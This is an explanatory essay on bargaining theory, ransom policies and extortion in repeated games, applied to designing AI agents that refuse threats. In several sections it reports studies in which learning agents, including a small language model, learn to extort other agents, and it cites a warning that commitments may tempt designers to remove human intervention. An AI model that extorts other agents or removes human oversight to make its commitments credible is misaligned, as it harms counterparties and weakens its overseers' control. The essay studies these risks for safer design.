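# Designing AI agents that credibly refuse to give in to threats from other agents

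## Threats, commitments and the condition under which refusal deters

An AI agent is a program that pursues goals for a person or organisation, called its principal, and makes many decisions without asking first. Other agents can threaten an agent that controls money, data or access to a service, demanding that it hand something over or suffer harm. Bargaining theory, the part of economics and game theory that deals with how parties with opposed interests divide something between them, covers whether the agent should ever give in and how it could convince others that it never will. Economists worked out the central ideas in the 1950s, with wage disputes and nuclear deterrence in mind. AI researchers have taken them up partly because software may be able to bind itself in ways that people cannot. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that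 an AI system could commit itself to erasing private information someone has shown it, while a person cannot reliably forget at will.

The simplest policy for such an agent is flat refusal, meaning it never concedes to any threat. Researchers have also proposed programs that read each other's code before acting, extra goals that draw threats away from what the principal values, and procedures for settling on a milder outcome when demands clash. All of these approaches use the same simple model of a threat.

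### The threat game

A threat, in the sense used here, is an announcement that one agent (the threatener) will harm another (the target) unless the target meets a demand, even though doing so would also leave the threatener worse off. A target that meets the demand makes a concession. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes announcements of an act that the speaker would have no incentive to perform, either before or after the event, from warnings about what the speaker would want to do anyway. A shop that tells a rival it will match any price cut is probably giving such a warning. People dispute where threats end and lawful pressure begins, but clear cases are easy to find. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements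 attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she goes through with it, she has spent her money only to make Bob worse off.

Suppose a shop owner has an AI agent run an online shop. Another agent demands $100 and threatens to flood the shop's site with junk traffic for a day if it isn't paid. The flood would cost the shop $500 in lost sales and the threatener $20 in rented computers. There are four possible outcomes.

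| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; the target concedes | −100 | +100 |
| Threat; the target refuses; the threatener attacks | −500 | −20 |
| Threat; the target refuses; the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

The layout is close to the one in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture that the economist Daniel Ellsberg first gave in 1959. In Ellsberg's version, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the answer or punish.

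The third row is the wasteful one, because moving from it to any other row is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off. Switching from a policy of conceding to a policy of refusing is not a Pareto improvement, because the threatener loses the $100 it would have collected. Oesterheld and colleagues point to this as a difference between flat refusal and the redirecting of threats, which they favour. The difference also matters in practice, because a threatener that stands to lose from a refusal policy has a reason to ignore it or to make its own commitment first.

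### Why both sides need to bind themselves

Suppose the encounter happens once and neither side can commit in advance. If the shop's agent refuses, carrying out the threat would lose the threatener $20 and gain it nothing, so it walks away. The shop's agent can predict this, so it refuses, and the threatener can predict the refusal, so it makes no threat. This is the threatener's commitment problem. Carrying out a refused threat never benefits the threatener by itself, and a target that knows this has no reason to concede. Slantchev (2014) observes in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, that someone who makes a promise loses something when it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat loses something when it fails.

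A commitment changes the result. It is a restriction on one's own later choices that holds even when one would gain by breaking it. Suppose the threatener starts a program that nobody can stop and that will attack at midnight unless the money has arrived. The shop's agent now chooses between losing $100 and losing $500, so it pays. In a phrase Schelling borrowed from accident law, the committed party leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage.

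The target also has a commitment problem. Once a committed threat has arrived, refusing costs the shop $400 more than paying, so an agent that merely intends to refuse will have good reason to change its mind, and a competent threatener will count on this. A committed refusal is a policy of refusing that the target binds itself to before any threat arrives. If the threatener knows about this policy, it stays away, because it would lose $20 otherwise. If both sides have bound themselves, the attack goes ahead and each gets its worst outcome in the table, so clashes between two committed agents need separate treatment.

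A commitment to refuse threats deters only if the other side believes it, and it is credible if the other side believes it for reasons it can check. Schelling's standard illustration is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, and to convince the seller he only has to show the contract. Schelling also pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A commitment that rests on a contract therefore holds only as long as the other signatory is unwilling to renegotiate.

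Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can make an irrevocable commitment, put up a forfeit that would be lost by backing down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational (or be so). Targets can also use the first two. Schelling thought that sheer obstinacy might serve a target best of all, because real obstinacy is more convincing than feigned obstinacy.

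The target has to commit to refusing before the threatener commits to the threat. Schelling remarked that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the threatener is already committed. In one of his examples of early commitment, police forces issued numbered traffic tickets that could not be erased, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could not give in to a threat. In another, some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and the lock.

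The truck sign is also an example of delegation, the form of commitment closest to the case of AI agents. Schelling described two ways in which sending an agent changes a negotiation. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and that the other side can see. Or the agent can have incentives of its own that differ from the principal's. That difference can hurt as easily as help. Tim Harford, in a column that InvestSMART republished as *The art of blackmail* (2013), recounts a bank robbery of December 1958 in which a woman put a glass of clear liquid on the counter with a note saying it was acid. Throwing it would have gained her only a longer sentence, so a cool teller might have refused. The teller paid. It was the bank's money, so conceding cost the teller almost nothing, and banks went on to install locks and alarms that their staff could not override. (At her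 second attempt the police caught the woman, and the glass held tap water.)

An AI agent could give its principal's money too little weight and fail its principal as the teller did, or it could work like the lock. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to serve as commitment devices that carry out instructions with complicated conditions. They warn that such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which creates an incentive to remove humans from decisions where a mistake could be disastrous.

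### The deterrence threshold

How firm does a refusal have to be? Let *p* be the probability, in the threatener's estimate, that the target will concede. If the threatener carries out every threat that the target refuses, making the threat brings it on average

100*p* − 20(1 − *p*).

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 20/120, or one in six. In general a threat pays only if

*p* > cost / (cost + demand),

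where the cost is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. If the threatener thinks the shop's agent will pay one time in ten, it expects to gain $10 from concessions and lose $18 on refusals, and a threatener that cares about money will leave the shop alone.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used a threshold of the same type for nuclear war. His "critical risk" was the probability of an enemy first strike at which a government would be indifferent between striking first itself and waiting. He argued that defence planners should consider how their choices affected this threshold as well as the enemy's expectations. The same advice applies to the target of a threat, which can try to lower *p* or to raise the threshold by making threats worse for the threatener to carry out.

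The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* illustrates how much the second method can do. Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000. The threshold is 500/1,500, or one in three. If Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, her cost of carrying out the threat rises to $2,500. The threshold rises to 2,500/3,500, about 71%, so Bob would not be worth threatening even if he conceded two times in three. But Alice has to believe that he would press his button, which is the original commitment problem again, and if deterrence fails, he loses $1,000 more than he would have without the button.

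The formula does not include the harm to the target. The $500 of lost sales affects whether the target gives in, and therefore *p*, but for a fixed *p* a more destructive threat is no more profitable than a mild one. The threshold falls as the demand grows. At a cost of $20, it is about 29% for a demand of $50 and just under 5% for a demand of $400. By this formula, large demands are harder to deter, though a target also has more reason to refuse them.

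This result depends partly on the assumption that the threatener always follows through. A threatener could instead set up a device to attack with some probability *f* after a refusal, which strategists call brinkmanship. If the shop's agent has no commitment of its own, it compares a certain loss of $100 with an expected loss of $500*f*, and does better to pay if *f* is above one in five. When *f* is near one in five, a refusal costs the threatener only about $4 on average, and the threshold drops from 17% to under 4%. A reputation for refusing that is strong enough to deter full-sized threats could therefore fail against scaled-down ones, although these do less damage on average when the target refuses. Schelling suggested a related tactic for threateners, breaking one large threat into a series of small ones so that carrying out the first few makes the rest believable.

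It matters more for the design of an agent that *p* is the threatener's belief about whether the agent will pay. Suppose the shop's agent really will never pay, but the threatener is only 70% sure of this and assumes that an agent without such a policy always pays. Then *p* is 30%, well above one in six, so the threatener makes the threat, the agent refuses, and the shop loses $500. With these numbers, the threatener has to be more than five-sixths sure that the policy is genuine before it will stay away. Likewise, if a threatener cannot tell one shop from another, more than five-sixths of all shops must refuse to deter it, and a single refuser among many payers gets no protection. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that this makes protection against threats somewhat like a public good: every refuser helps to discourage threats against everybody, but each would prefer that others bore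 the cost.

The threshold also implies that flat refusal is stricter than deterrence requires. An agent known to concede at random one time in ten would deter this threatener just as well, and would lose slightly less on average to any threatener that came anyway ($460 instead of $500). An agent probably couldn't gain much from this, because a single observed payment is enough to show that a rule of never paying has been broken, while a rule of paying a tenth of the time takes a long record to confirm. Schelling thought that convincing commitments usually have to rest on a principle, because others can ask of any point on a continuous scale why it should not be the next point along.

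### When refusing costs the target less than conceding

Deterrence is only worth having at the right price. Over some period, say a year, suppose that a policy of conceding would draw *r* threats, and that a policy of refusing would draw *q* threats that the threateners actually carry out. Conceding costs the shop 100*r* and refusing costs it 500*q*. Refusing is better only if

500*q* < 100*r*,

so *q* has to be less than a fifth of *r*. If paying would bring ten demands a year, the shop can afford one attack a year under a policy of refusal, but not three. With two it breaks even.

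For a single threat that is already committed, *r* and *q* are both 1, and conceding leaves the agent better off than refusing. Refusal is therefore justified only by the threats it prevents. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about states that will not negotiate with terrorists. Such states may sacrifice some lives but save more over the long term through the reputation they gain.

Paying tends to raise *r* because it shows that the target will pay, so *Factors of extortion scenarios* warns that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost far more than $10,000. Paying may also fail to prevent an attack, because the threatener's promise to hold back has a commitment problem too. If one payment in ten were followed by an attack anyway, each concession would cost the shop $150 on average, and refusing would cost less whenever *q* was below three-tenths of *r*. Bluffs are not counted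 in *q* and cost a refuser nothing, so a target that faces mostly bluffers does well to refuse even if the threats keep coming.

A high ratio of harm to demand greatly weakens the case for refusal. If the attack would cost the shop $50,000 and the demand were still $100, refusal would pay only if it led to fewer than one attack for every 500 demands that conceding would have drawn. The deterrence threshold does not depend on the harm, so an agent that guards something very valuable takes on more risk without gaining any more deterrence. This is probably the most serious difficulty for flat refusal as a general rule, and it explains the interest in policies that reduce the damage from a failed threat without changing the probability of concession.

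### Threateners whom refusal does not deter

Suppose ten agents would each threaten, once, a shop that pays when threatened. If the shop commits to refusing, most of them may drop out, but the shop is better off only if fewer than two go ahead and attack. It therefore matters which agents would attack anyway, and there are five kinds of them.

- Some threateners cannot observe the policy. A program that sends the same demand to thousands of addresses does not examine any of them, and if a fifth of the recipients pay, the sender is above its threshold and the refusers among them suffer. Schelling called a commitment that the other side cannot see a needless surrender of flexibility. Slantchev recalls the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds an automatic doomsday machine and does not tell the Americans.

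- Some see the policy and do not believe it. They have a reason, since every target gains by announcing that it never pays, whether or not this is true. Slantchev gives the case of a totalitarian leader who cannot believe that a US president's hands are really tied by Congress. If they are, the tied hands produce the very deadlock that they were supposed to prevent.

- Others have already bound themselves to act. The midnight program in the shop example attacks whatever it learns at eleven o'clock. Schelling imagined bargainers who commit themselves by letter, each signing before the other's letter arrives. Neither has made an error of reasoning, and they end in stalemate all the same.

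- For others the harm is nearly free. If the flood of traffic costs $1 instead of $20, the threshold falls to 1/101, and the threatener has to be about 99% sure of a refusal before it gives up. Hammond and colleagues note that AI could make attacks on computer systems cheaper without improving defences to match. Reputation can have the same effect. A threatener that expects to make many more threats may regard a $20 attack as advertising, and then its true cost is lower than $20 and may even be negative.

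- Finally, some want the harm for its own sake. A competitor that would gain $50 from the shop's bad day will attack if the shop refuses, and no value of *p* makes its threat unprofitable. Strictly speaking this is a warning and not a threat, because the competitor would want to act anyway.

Refusing would not discourage the last kind of competitor, and paying it $100 would save the shop $500. But if the shop's agent makes an exception for attackers that would strike anyway, ordinary threateners will try to look like them. Schelling pointed out that a threatener may pretend to want revenge enough to accept its own losses, and Ellsberg's list of techniques includes appearing irrational.

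## Refusing ransom: what the record of governments and companies shows

Kidnapping for ransom is the closest thing to a real-world test of committed refusal. The United States and the United Kingdom have long publicly refused to make concessions to terrorists who hold their citizens, while several other governments reportedly pay. If refusal deters kidnappers, they should take fewer Americans and Britons than they otherwise would. Researchers disagree about whether this happens, but agree much more about what happens to the hostages.

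Unlike in the shop example, most of a kidnapper's cost comes before the demand, in finding, seizing and guarding the victim, and the kidnapper bears it whether or not anyone pays. The deterrence threshold is then roughly that cost divided by the demand. A refusal policy has to deter the kidnapper before the abduction, because giving up afterwards saves the kidnapper little.

The American no-concessions policy began almost by accident. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the RAND Corporation, traces it to March 1973, when the group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said in answer to a question at a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the broadcast and hours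 later murdered both men and a Belgian official. Nixon's answer became general policy, but it binds only the government. Families and employers may still pay, and other governments have often made concessions to free Americans.

### Whether concessions bring more kidnappings

The main statistical evidence for refusal comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016), which studied political kidnappings between 1978 and 2013 in three groups of countries: the US and UK, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Its model treats the number of kidnappings as a random count around an average rate that can jump at dates estimated from the data. For 2001–2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group.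 For the whole period, the increase was 26% to 57%.

In a university press release, Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), Sandler said more simply that each hostage bought back leads to about one more abduction. If that is literally true, a government that always conceded would face kidnappings indefinitely, because each release would lead to another.

The groups differ less than their labels suggest. By the study's figures, which Jenkins reports, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans in 2001–2013 and in 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the paying countries. Before 2001 the American figure was 23.1%, slightly above the 20.2% for the payers. Some of those concessions came from other governments, and some from secret American deals. The contrast in behaviour therefore dates only from 2001, and even then it would change a kidnapper's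 decision only if the chance of concessions he needed to go ahead was between about 11% and 24%.

A rival explanation is where the kidnappers operated. Jenkins points to anecdotal evidence that after 2001 al-Qaeda's kidnappers took many of their victims in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Brandt and his co-authors found that kidnappings rose after 2006 for the European Union and after 2008 for the paying countries. A campaign in that region could have produced a similar pattern whatever the governments did.

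A second test used a different database and a broader measure. In *Negotiating with terrorists*, Arin, Feess and Reich (2011) examined 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. They compared each country's rate of negotiation with an index that combined the number of events, hostages and deaths. Because more terror might also cause more negotiation, they used values from earlier years to separate that effect from the effect of negotiation on terror. A 1% rise in the negotiation rate raised the index by about 0.7%. They found no sign that terrorists who were refused negotiations turned to bombings instead.

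One of their results doesn't fit the usual explanation well. Successful negotiations had a smaller effect (about 0.4%) than negotiations in general, although a kidnapper who cares about ransom should respond more to payment than to talk. The three economists suggest that talking without paying leaves terrorists hoping for better luck next time. The negotiation rate may also reflect other differences between the countries. In monthly data, negotiation was associated with more terror in Iraq and Lebanon but less in Colombia.

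### Whom kidnappers take

Simple counts show no sign that refusing ransom protects a country's citizens from kidnapping. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, against 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counted 1,185 Western hostages of terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. Americans were again the largest group, with 225 hostages, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons.

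These totals don't refute Brandt and his colleagues. Neither count adjusts for how many citizens of each country live and work in dangerous places, and Sandler himself expects Americans to be the top target under any policy. He claims that concessions would have made the American total even higher, which a ranking by nationality can't test.

Jenkins gives three reasons why kidnappers might ignore a refusal policy, and they largely match the kinds of threatener whom refusal fails to deter in the shop example. First, some kidnappers don't know about the policy. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 American kidnappings. Second, some don't believe it, and they have had reason not to. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, and the kidnappers released some hostages but took others.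 Third, some don't care whether the government refuses, which Jenkins thinks is the most important reason. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs, carried out 118 of the kidnappings, and a gang will take a family's money as readily as a government's. Other captors want publicity, a shield against bombing, or a concession from a different government.

Many kidnappers also don't choose their victims by nationality. A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, which Jenkins summarises, concluded that jihadist groups mostly seize people opportunistically. In some countries gangs take anyone they can and sell the captives on. If kidnappers learn a victim's nationality only afterwards, a national policy can't affect whom they take, only what happens next.

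The data are poor. Horner counts 84 American victims since 2001, while New America counts 225, partly because it includes kidnappings by pirates and covers three more years. The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018) reports a larger gap between the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 325 kidnappings by the Colombian guerrilla group FARC, and Colombian records, which list more than 30 times as many. The missing cases are probably not a random sample, since a family that pays quietly within a week may tell nobody, while a murdered hostage makes the news. That would make paying countries look stricter about ransoms and safer from kidnapping than they are.

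### What happens to hostages whose governments refuse

The evidence on what happens to hostages is much clearer. In Loertscher and Milton's data, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Westerners. New America found that 81% of jihadists' hostages from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages in Syria. It murdered three of the four Americans it held there, and the fourth died in captivity.

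Refusal may not explain the whole gap, because jihadists also had a particular hatred of the United States. The captor's identity matters, since Jenkins notes that jihadist groups killed 32% of their British hostages and other kidnappers only 6%. But France had a similar reputation to the United States among jihadists, and its citizens went free far more often. France also moved towards refusal in 2010, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that. However, France began attempting more rescues at the same time, and some hostages died in the raids or in reprisal for them.

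Release rates also suggest that some ransom payments go unrecorded. In the concession data, kidnappers won something in about 21% of European Union cases in 2001–2013, yet roughly four in five of the jihadists' hostages from those countries went home. The samples differ, and captives sometimes escape or are rescued, but secret ransoms probably explain part of the difference. The governments concerned deny paying them.

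If the highest estimate from Brandt and his colleagues is right, 100 kidnappings under refusal would become 187 under concession. At the West Point rates, captors would kill 47 of the 100 hostages and about 22 of the 187. Concessions would have to roughly quadruple the number of kidnappings before refusal saved hostages' lives on balance. This calculation is too rough to take at face value, since it applies jihadist killing rates to every case and assumes that policy explains the whole American gap. It also leaves out the weapons that ransoms buy, and denying terrorists that money has become a main purpose of the American policy. But it shows that a real deterrent effect would not be enough to justify refusal.

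### Punishing kidnappers and blocking payment

Latin American governments tried different approaches to kidnappings in the early 1970s, and Jenkins thinks concessions made matters worse. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador soon after. Argentina's government refused to bargain, so guerrillas targeted companies instead, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay also refused, and kidnappings continued there. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries, after brutal campaigns against the groups responsible. Jenkins concludes from these and later cases that catching kidnappers reduces kidnappings more than any policy on concessions does.

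Italy went further and tried to make payment impossible. Law 82 of March 1991 required magistrates to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and close family, which had previously been optional. It also restricted kidnap insurance.

Kidnapping in Italy then faded away, but the law probably contributed little. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study centred on the Calabrian mafia, compiles records of 688 kidnappings between 1968 and 2012. They averaged 46 a year in 1974–84 and had already dropped to about ten a year in 1985–94. Drug trafficking offered safer profits, prison terms became harsher, and at Luino state forces killed an entire gang before it could carry out a kidnapping. Barbieri and Mete also think it highly likely that ransoms continued after 1991, some of them paid from covert state funds. In one case of a ransom paid despite the freeze, reported in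 The Independent's *Hostage freed*, the kidnappers of the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini held him for 237 days, cut off part of both his ears and collected five billion lire.

The law may instead have changed the form of the crime. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, analysed 134 Sardinian kidnappings that the victims survived. After 1991 the cases split into very short ones, over before the police could act, and very long ones averaging about 200 days, perhaps because families needed time to raise money in secret. Only about 17 of the cases fall under the law, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Families who want to evade a freeze also have a reason not to report the crime, and short kidnappings are the easiest to hide. *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019), a book chapter, holds that limiting families' ability to pay does reduce kidnapping,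 though it may also affect deaths.

Harsher punishment for kidnapping can also endanger hostages. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of Marginal Deterrence*, found that deaths in Italian kidnappings became more common when the penalty for kidnapping rose. A kidnapper who already faces a very long sentence has less to lose by killing the hostage.

### Bans on paying for ransomware

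Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 barred state agencies and local governments from paying. The UK is planning a wider ban. On 3 December, the Cabinet Office announced in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) that schools, councils and hospitals would no longer be allowed to pay. The ban will also cover operators of critical infrastructure, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). The government intends to enact it through a forthcoming National Security Bill.

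Ministers have dropped a proposal to require victims to get a licence before paying. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours, but victims won't have to disclose a payment until after they make it. Private companies outside the ban can still pay, so attackers could shift to them, as kidnappers in Argentina did when they moved from a government that refused to pay to companies that were willing to.

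A fall in the share of victims who pay would be weak evidence that such bans work. Victims may also refuse because they have good backups and don't need the key, or because they doubt that the criminals will keep their word. A ban that covers only public bodies can't directly explain a fall among private firms. Calculating the share also requires knowing how many victims there are, and the UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, has told Parliament that the government lacks a full picture. A better test would compare attacks on organisations inside and outside the ban, before and after it takes effect. Even that could mislead if covered organisations start hiding their payments, as Italian families did.

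### How far the comparison extends to AI agents

An AI agent that deals with many other agents is more like a government than a family, because it can expect repeated, similar demands and its principal can set its policy before the first one arrives. *Factors of extortion scenarios* cites the American policy as an example of how a public refusal can bind the target, who would lose credibility by giving in later.

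The largest difference is that kidnappers have to infer a government's policy from a record full of secret deals, whereas other agents may be able to read a program's code. That could remove the kind of doubt the arms sales to Iran created. But it isn't clear that the target would gain overall, because a threatener with readable code could also prove that it will carry out its threat, as the same essay points out. Reading the agent's code also wouldn't reveal whether its principal might pay separately, as American families do.

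## An extortioner against an agent that learns from its own payoffs

A government can decide on a refusal policy in advance and keep to it even in bad cases. Many AI agents instead get their policies by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high payoff. Suppose a developer trained the shop's agent only on episodes in which a committed threat had already arrived. In every episode, paying would earn a higher payoff than refusing, so the agent would learn to pay. It would never be rewarded for preventing a threat, because every episode would begin after one had been made.

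Game theorists have studied this problem most closely in a repeated game where the extortioner, without announcing a threat, makes cooperation the opponent's best reply and keeps most of the gains.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so in a single round both should defect. Over many rounds, players can reward and punish each other, for instance by playing tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

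Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can also force an unfair split. Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner can ensure that in the long run

(own payoff − 1) = χ × (opponent's payoff − 1).

The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times its opponent's.

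The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. One version for χ = 3 starts by defecting and then follows these rules:

- If both players cooperated, cooperate with probability 9/13.
- If only the opponent cooperated, cooperate with probability 7/13.
- If the opponent defected, defect.

Press and Dyson proved the result with determinants, which is why such strategies are called zero-determinant strategies, but there is a shorter argument. Count cooperating in a round as 1 and defecting as 0, and compare this number with the probability that the extortioner cooperates in the next round. Over a long game the average difference must be zero, because the extortioner's overall rate of cooperation is the same whether one starts counting at this round or the next. The rules make the difference equal, after every possible outcome, to 1/13 of

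(own payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1).

After mutual cooperation, for example, the difference is 9/13 − 1 = −4/13, and the expression is 2 − 6 = −4. The differences average zero, so the expression does too, which gives the formula above.

If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The opponent then averages about 1.91 (21/11) a round and the extortioner about 3.73 (41/11), more than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated. If the opponent always defects, the extortioner never cooperates and both get 1. Refusing therefore lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73.

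### Why a learner gives in

Suppose an agent has always defected against this extortioner and tries cooperating once. It loses 1 point in that round, then goes back to defecting. In the next round the extortioner cooperates with probability 7/13, which gives the agent 5 points instead of 1. On average the agent gains 4 × 7/13 − 1 = 15/13, or about 1.15 points, from the experiment, so a learner that repeats whatever raised its score will cooperate more. The extortioner gains three times as much, but a learner that tracks only its own score ignores this.

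Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with χ = 5 against an opponent that kept adjusting its strategy in small steps, each of which raised the opponent's own score. In all ten runs they plotted, and in many others, the opponent ended at the point that was best for the extortioner, where the opponent scored 1.59 and the extortioner 3.94. They didn't prove that this always happens, and the result depends on the payoffs. If mutual defection gave each player 2.6 points instead of 1, a learner that began by defecting would lose points on average when it first tried cooperating, and might never start to concede.

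An extortioner that never changes its strategy is like the threatener whose program will attack at midnight whatever happens. Press and Dyson describe such an extortioner as having "gone to lunch", which makes resistance futile. They compare facing an extortioner that is still watching and can change its terms to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing might then bring a better offer.

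### People against extortionate programs

People don't simply maximise their payoffs in this game. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a program, without being told what they were playing against. Half faced an extortionate program, and the others faced a generous one, which also rewarded cooperation but never took the larger share. The students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity. The χ = 3 program beat its opponents but earned about €0.19 a round, half of what full cooperation would have given it, while the generous programs earned about €0.24. For every 10% by which students cut their cooperation with the χ = 3 program, they lost about 1.1 cents a round and it lost 2.9.

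How well extortion worked against students depended on what they knew and how long they played. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested the same χ = 3 program and a generous one against 256 students. Games lasted 60 or 500 rounds, and only some students knew they were playing a computer. When they knew and had 500 rounds, their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The extortioner averaged 2.94 over the whole game, against 2.26 for the generous program, and 3.13 over the last 60 rounds. Neither knowing the opponent was a computer nor playing a long game was enough by itself to produce this rise in cooperation.

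Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Alternatively, the students may have seen less point in punishing a program to change its behaviour. Under either explanation, AI agents that learn from human behaviour may not learn to refuse extortion by other programs, which they will often be dealing with.

### Learners that discover extortion

Press and Dyson found their strategies by algebra, but agents can also learn such strategies through opponent shaping, in which one agent learns to influence what another agent learns. An early method, LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), accounts for how the other player will update its strategy. Pairs of ordinary learners ended up always defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly arrived at tit-for-tat.

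Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that an agent able to watch an ordinary learner over many games learned to extort it. The agent led the learner to cooperate early on, then exploited that cooperation towards the end. When two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. LOLA agents cooperated with each other only when they looked just a few learning steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

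Ending an agent's training before deployment isn't enough to protect it from extortion, as Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained an agent against randomly generated fixed opponents until it could work out, within a single 100-round game, what sort of opponent it faced and how best to reply. They then froze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, because the frozen agent still adapted during each game. With one standard training algorithm, the extortioner scored about 1.25 a round in a version of the game where mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0.

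Small language models can be shaped too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, against each other. The learner updated after every 20-round game and saw only the previous round's moves. The shaper updated only after five games and also saw a running count of past outcomes. After training, the shaper earned 3.96 a round and the learner 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners had earned 1.00 each. The learner would have earned ten times as much by always defecting, so its result was worse than conceding to a hard bargain. The models chose each move with a single token and no written reasoning, and Gemma 2 2B is far weaker than current models, which might notice what was happening.

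These results show that an agent aware of the other side's learning extorts it when the other side lacks that awareness, whereas the earlier LOLA experiments suggested that such awareness leads to cooperation. Shaping methods from before 2025 also relied on special features, such as assumptions about the opponent's learning rule. Weis and colleagues needed only ordinary reinforcement learning and a varied set of opponents, which is closer to how companies train AI agents.

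The evidence for larger language models is indirect. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played against five types of fixed opponent without being told which it faced. In one game, the model's probability of defecting rose sharply once its reasoning settled on the view that the opponent always cooperated. The frozen agent was open to extortion because it, too, worked out its opponent and played the best reply. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from several providers against 13 fixed strategies, but none was extortionate. A cheap and more direct test would be to run current models for 500 rounds against the χ = 3 program, as Wang and colleagues did with students.

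### Fixing a refusal that the payoff signal can't undo

If an agent learns to concede from its short-run payoffs, its developer has to build in a refusal that those payoffs can't change. Teaching the agent to refuse and then continuing to train it on its own payoffs may not work. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) started pairs of ordinary learners close to a good conditional policy, which cooperated about 95% of the time with a cooperator and 5% of the time with a defector. Cooperation began to decay after a few hundred training steps. The refusal also has to survive adaptation within a single conversation or game, as the frozen agent's experience shows.

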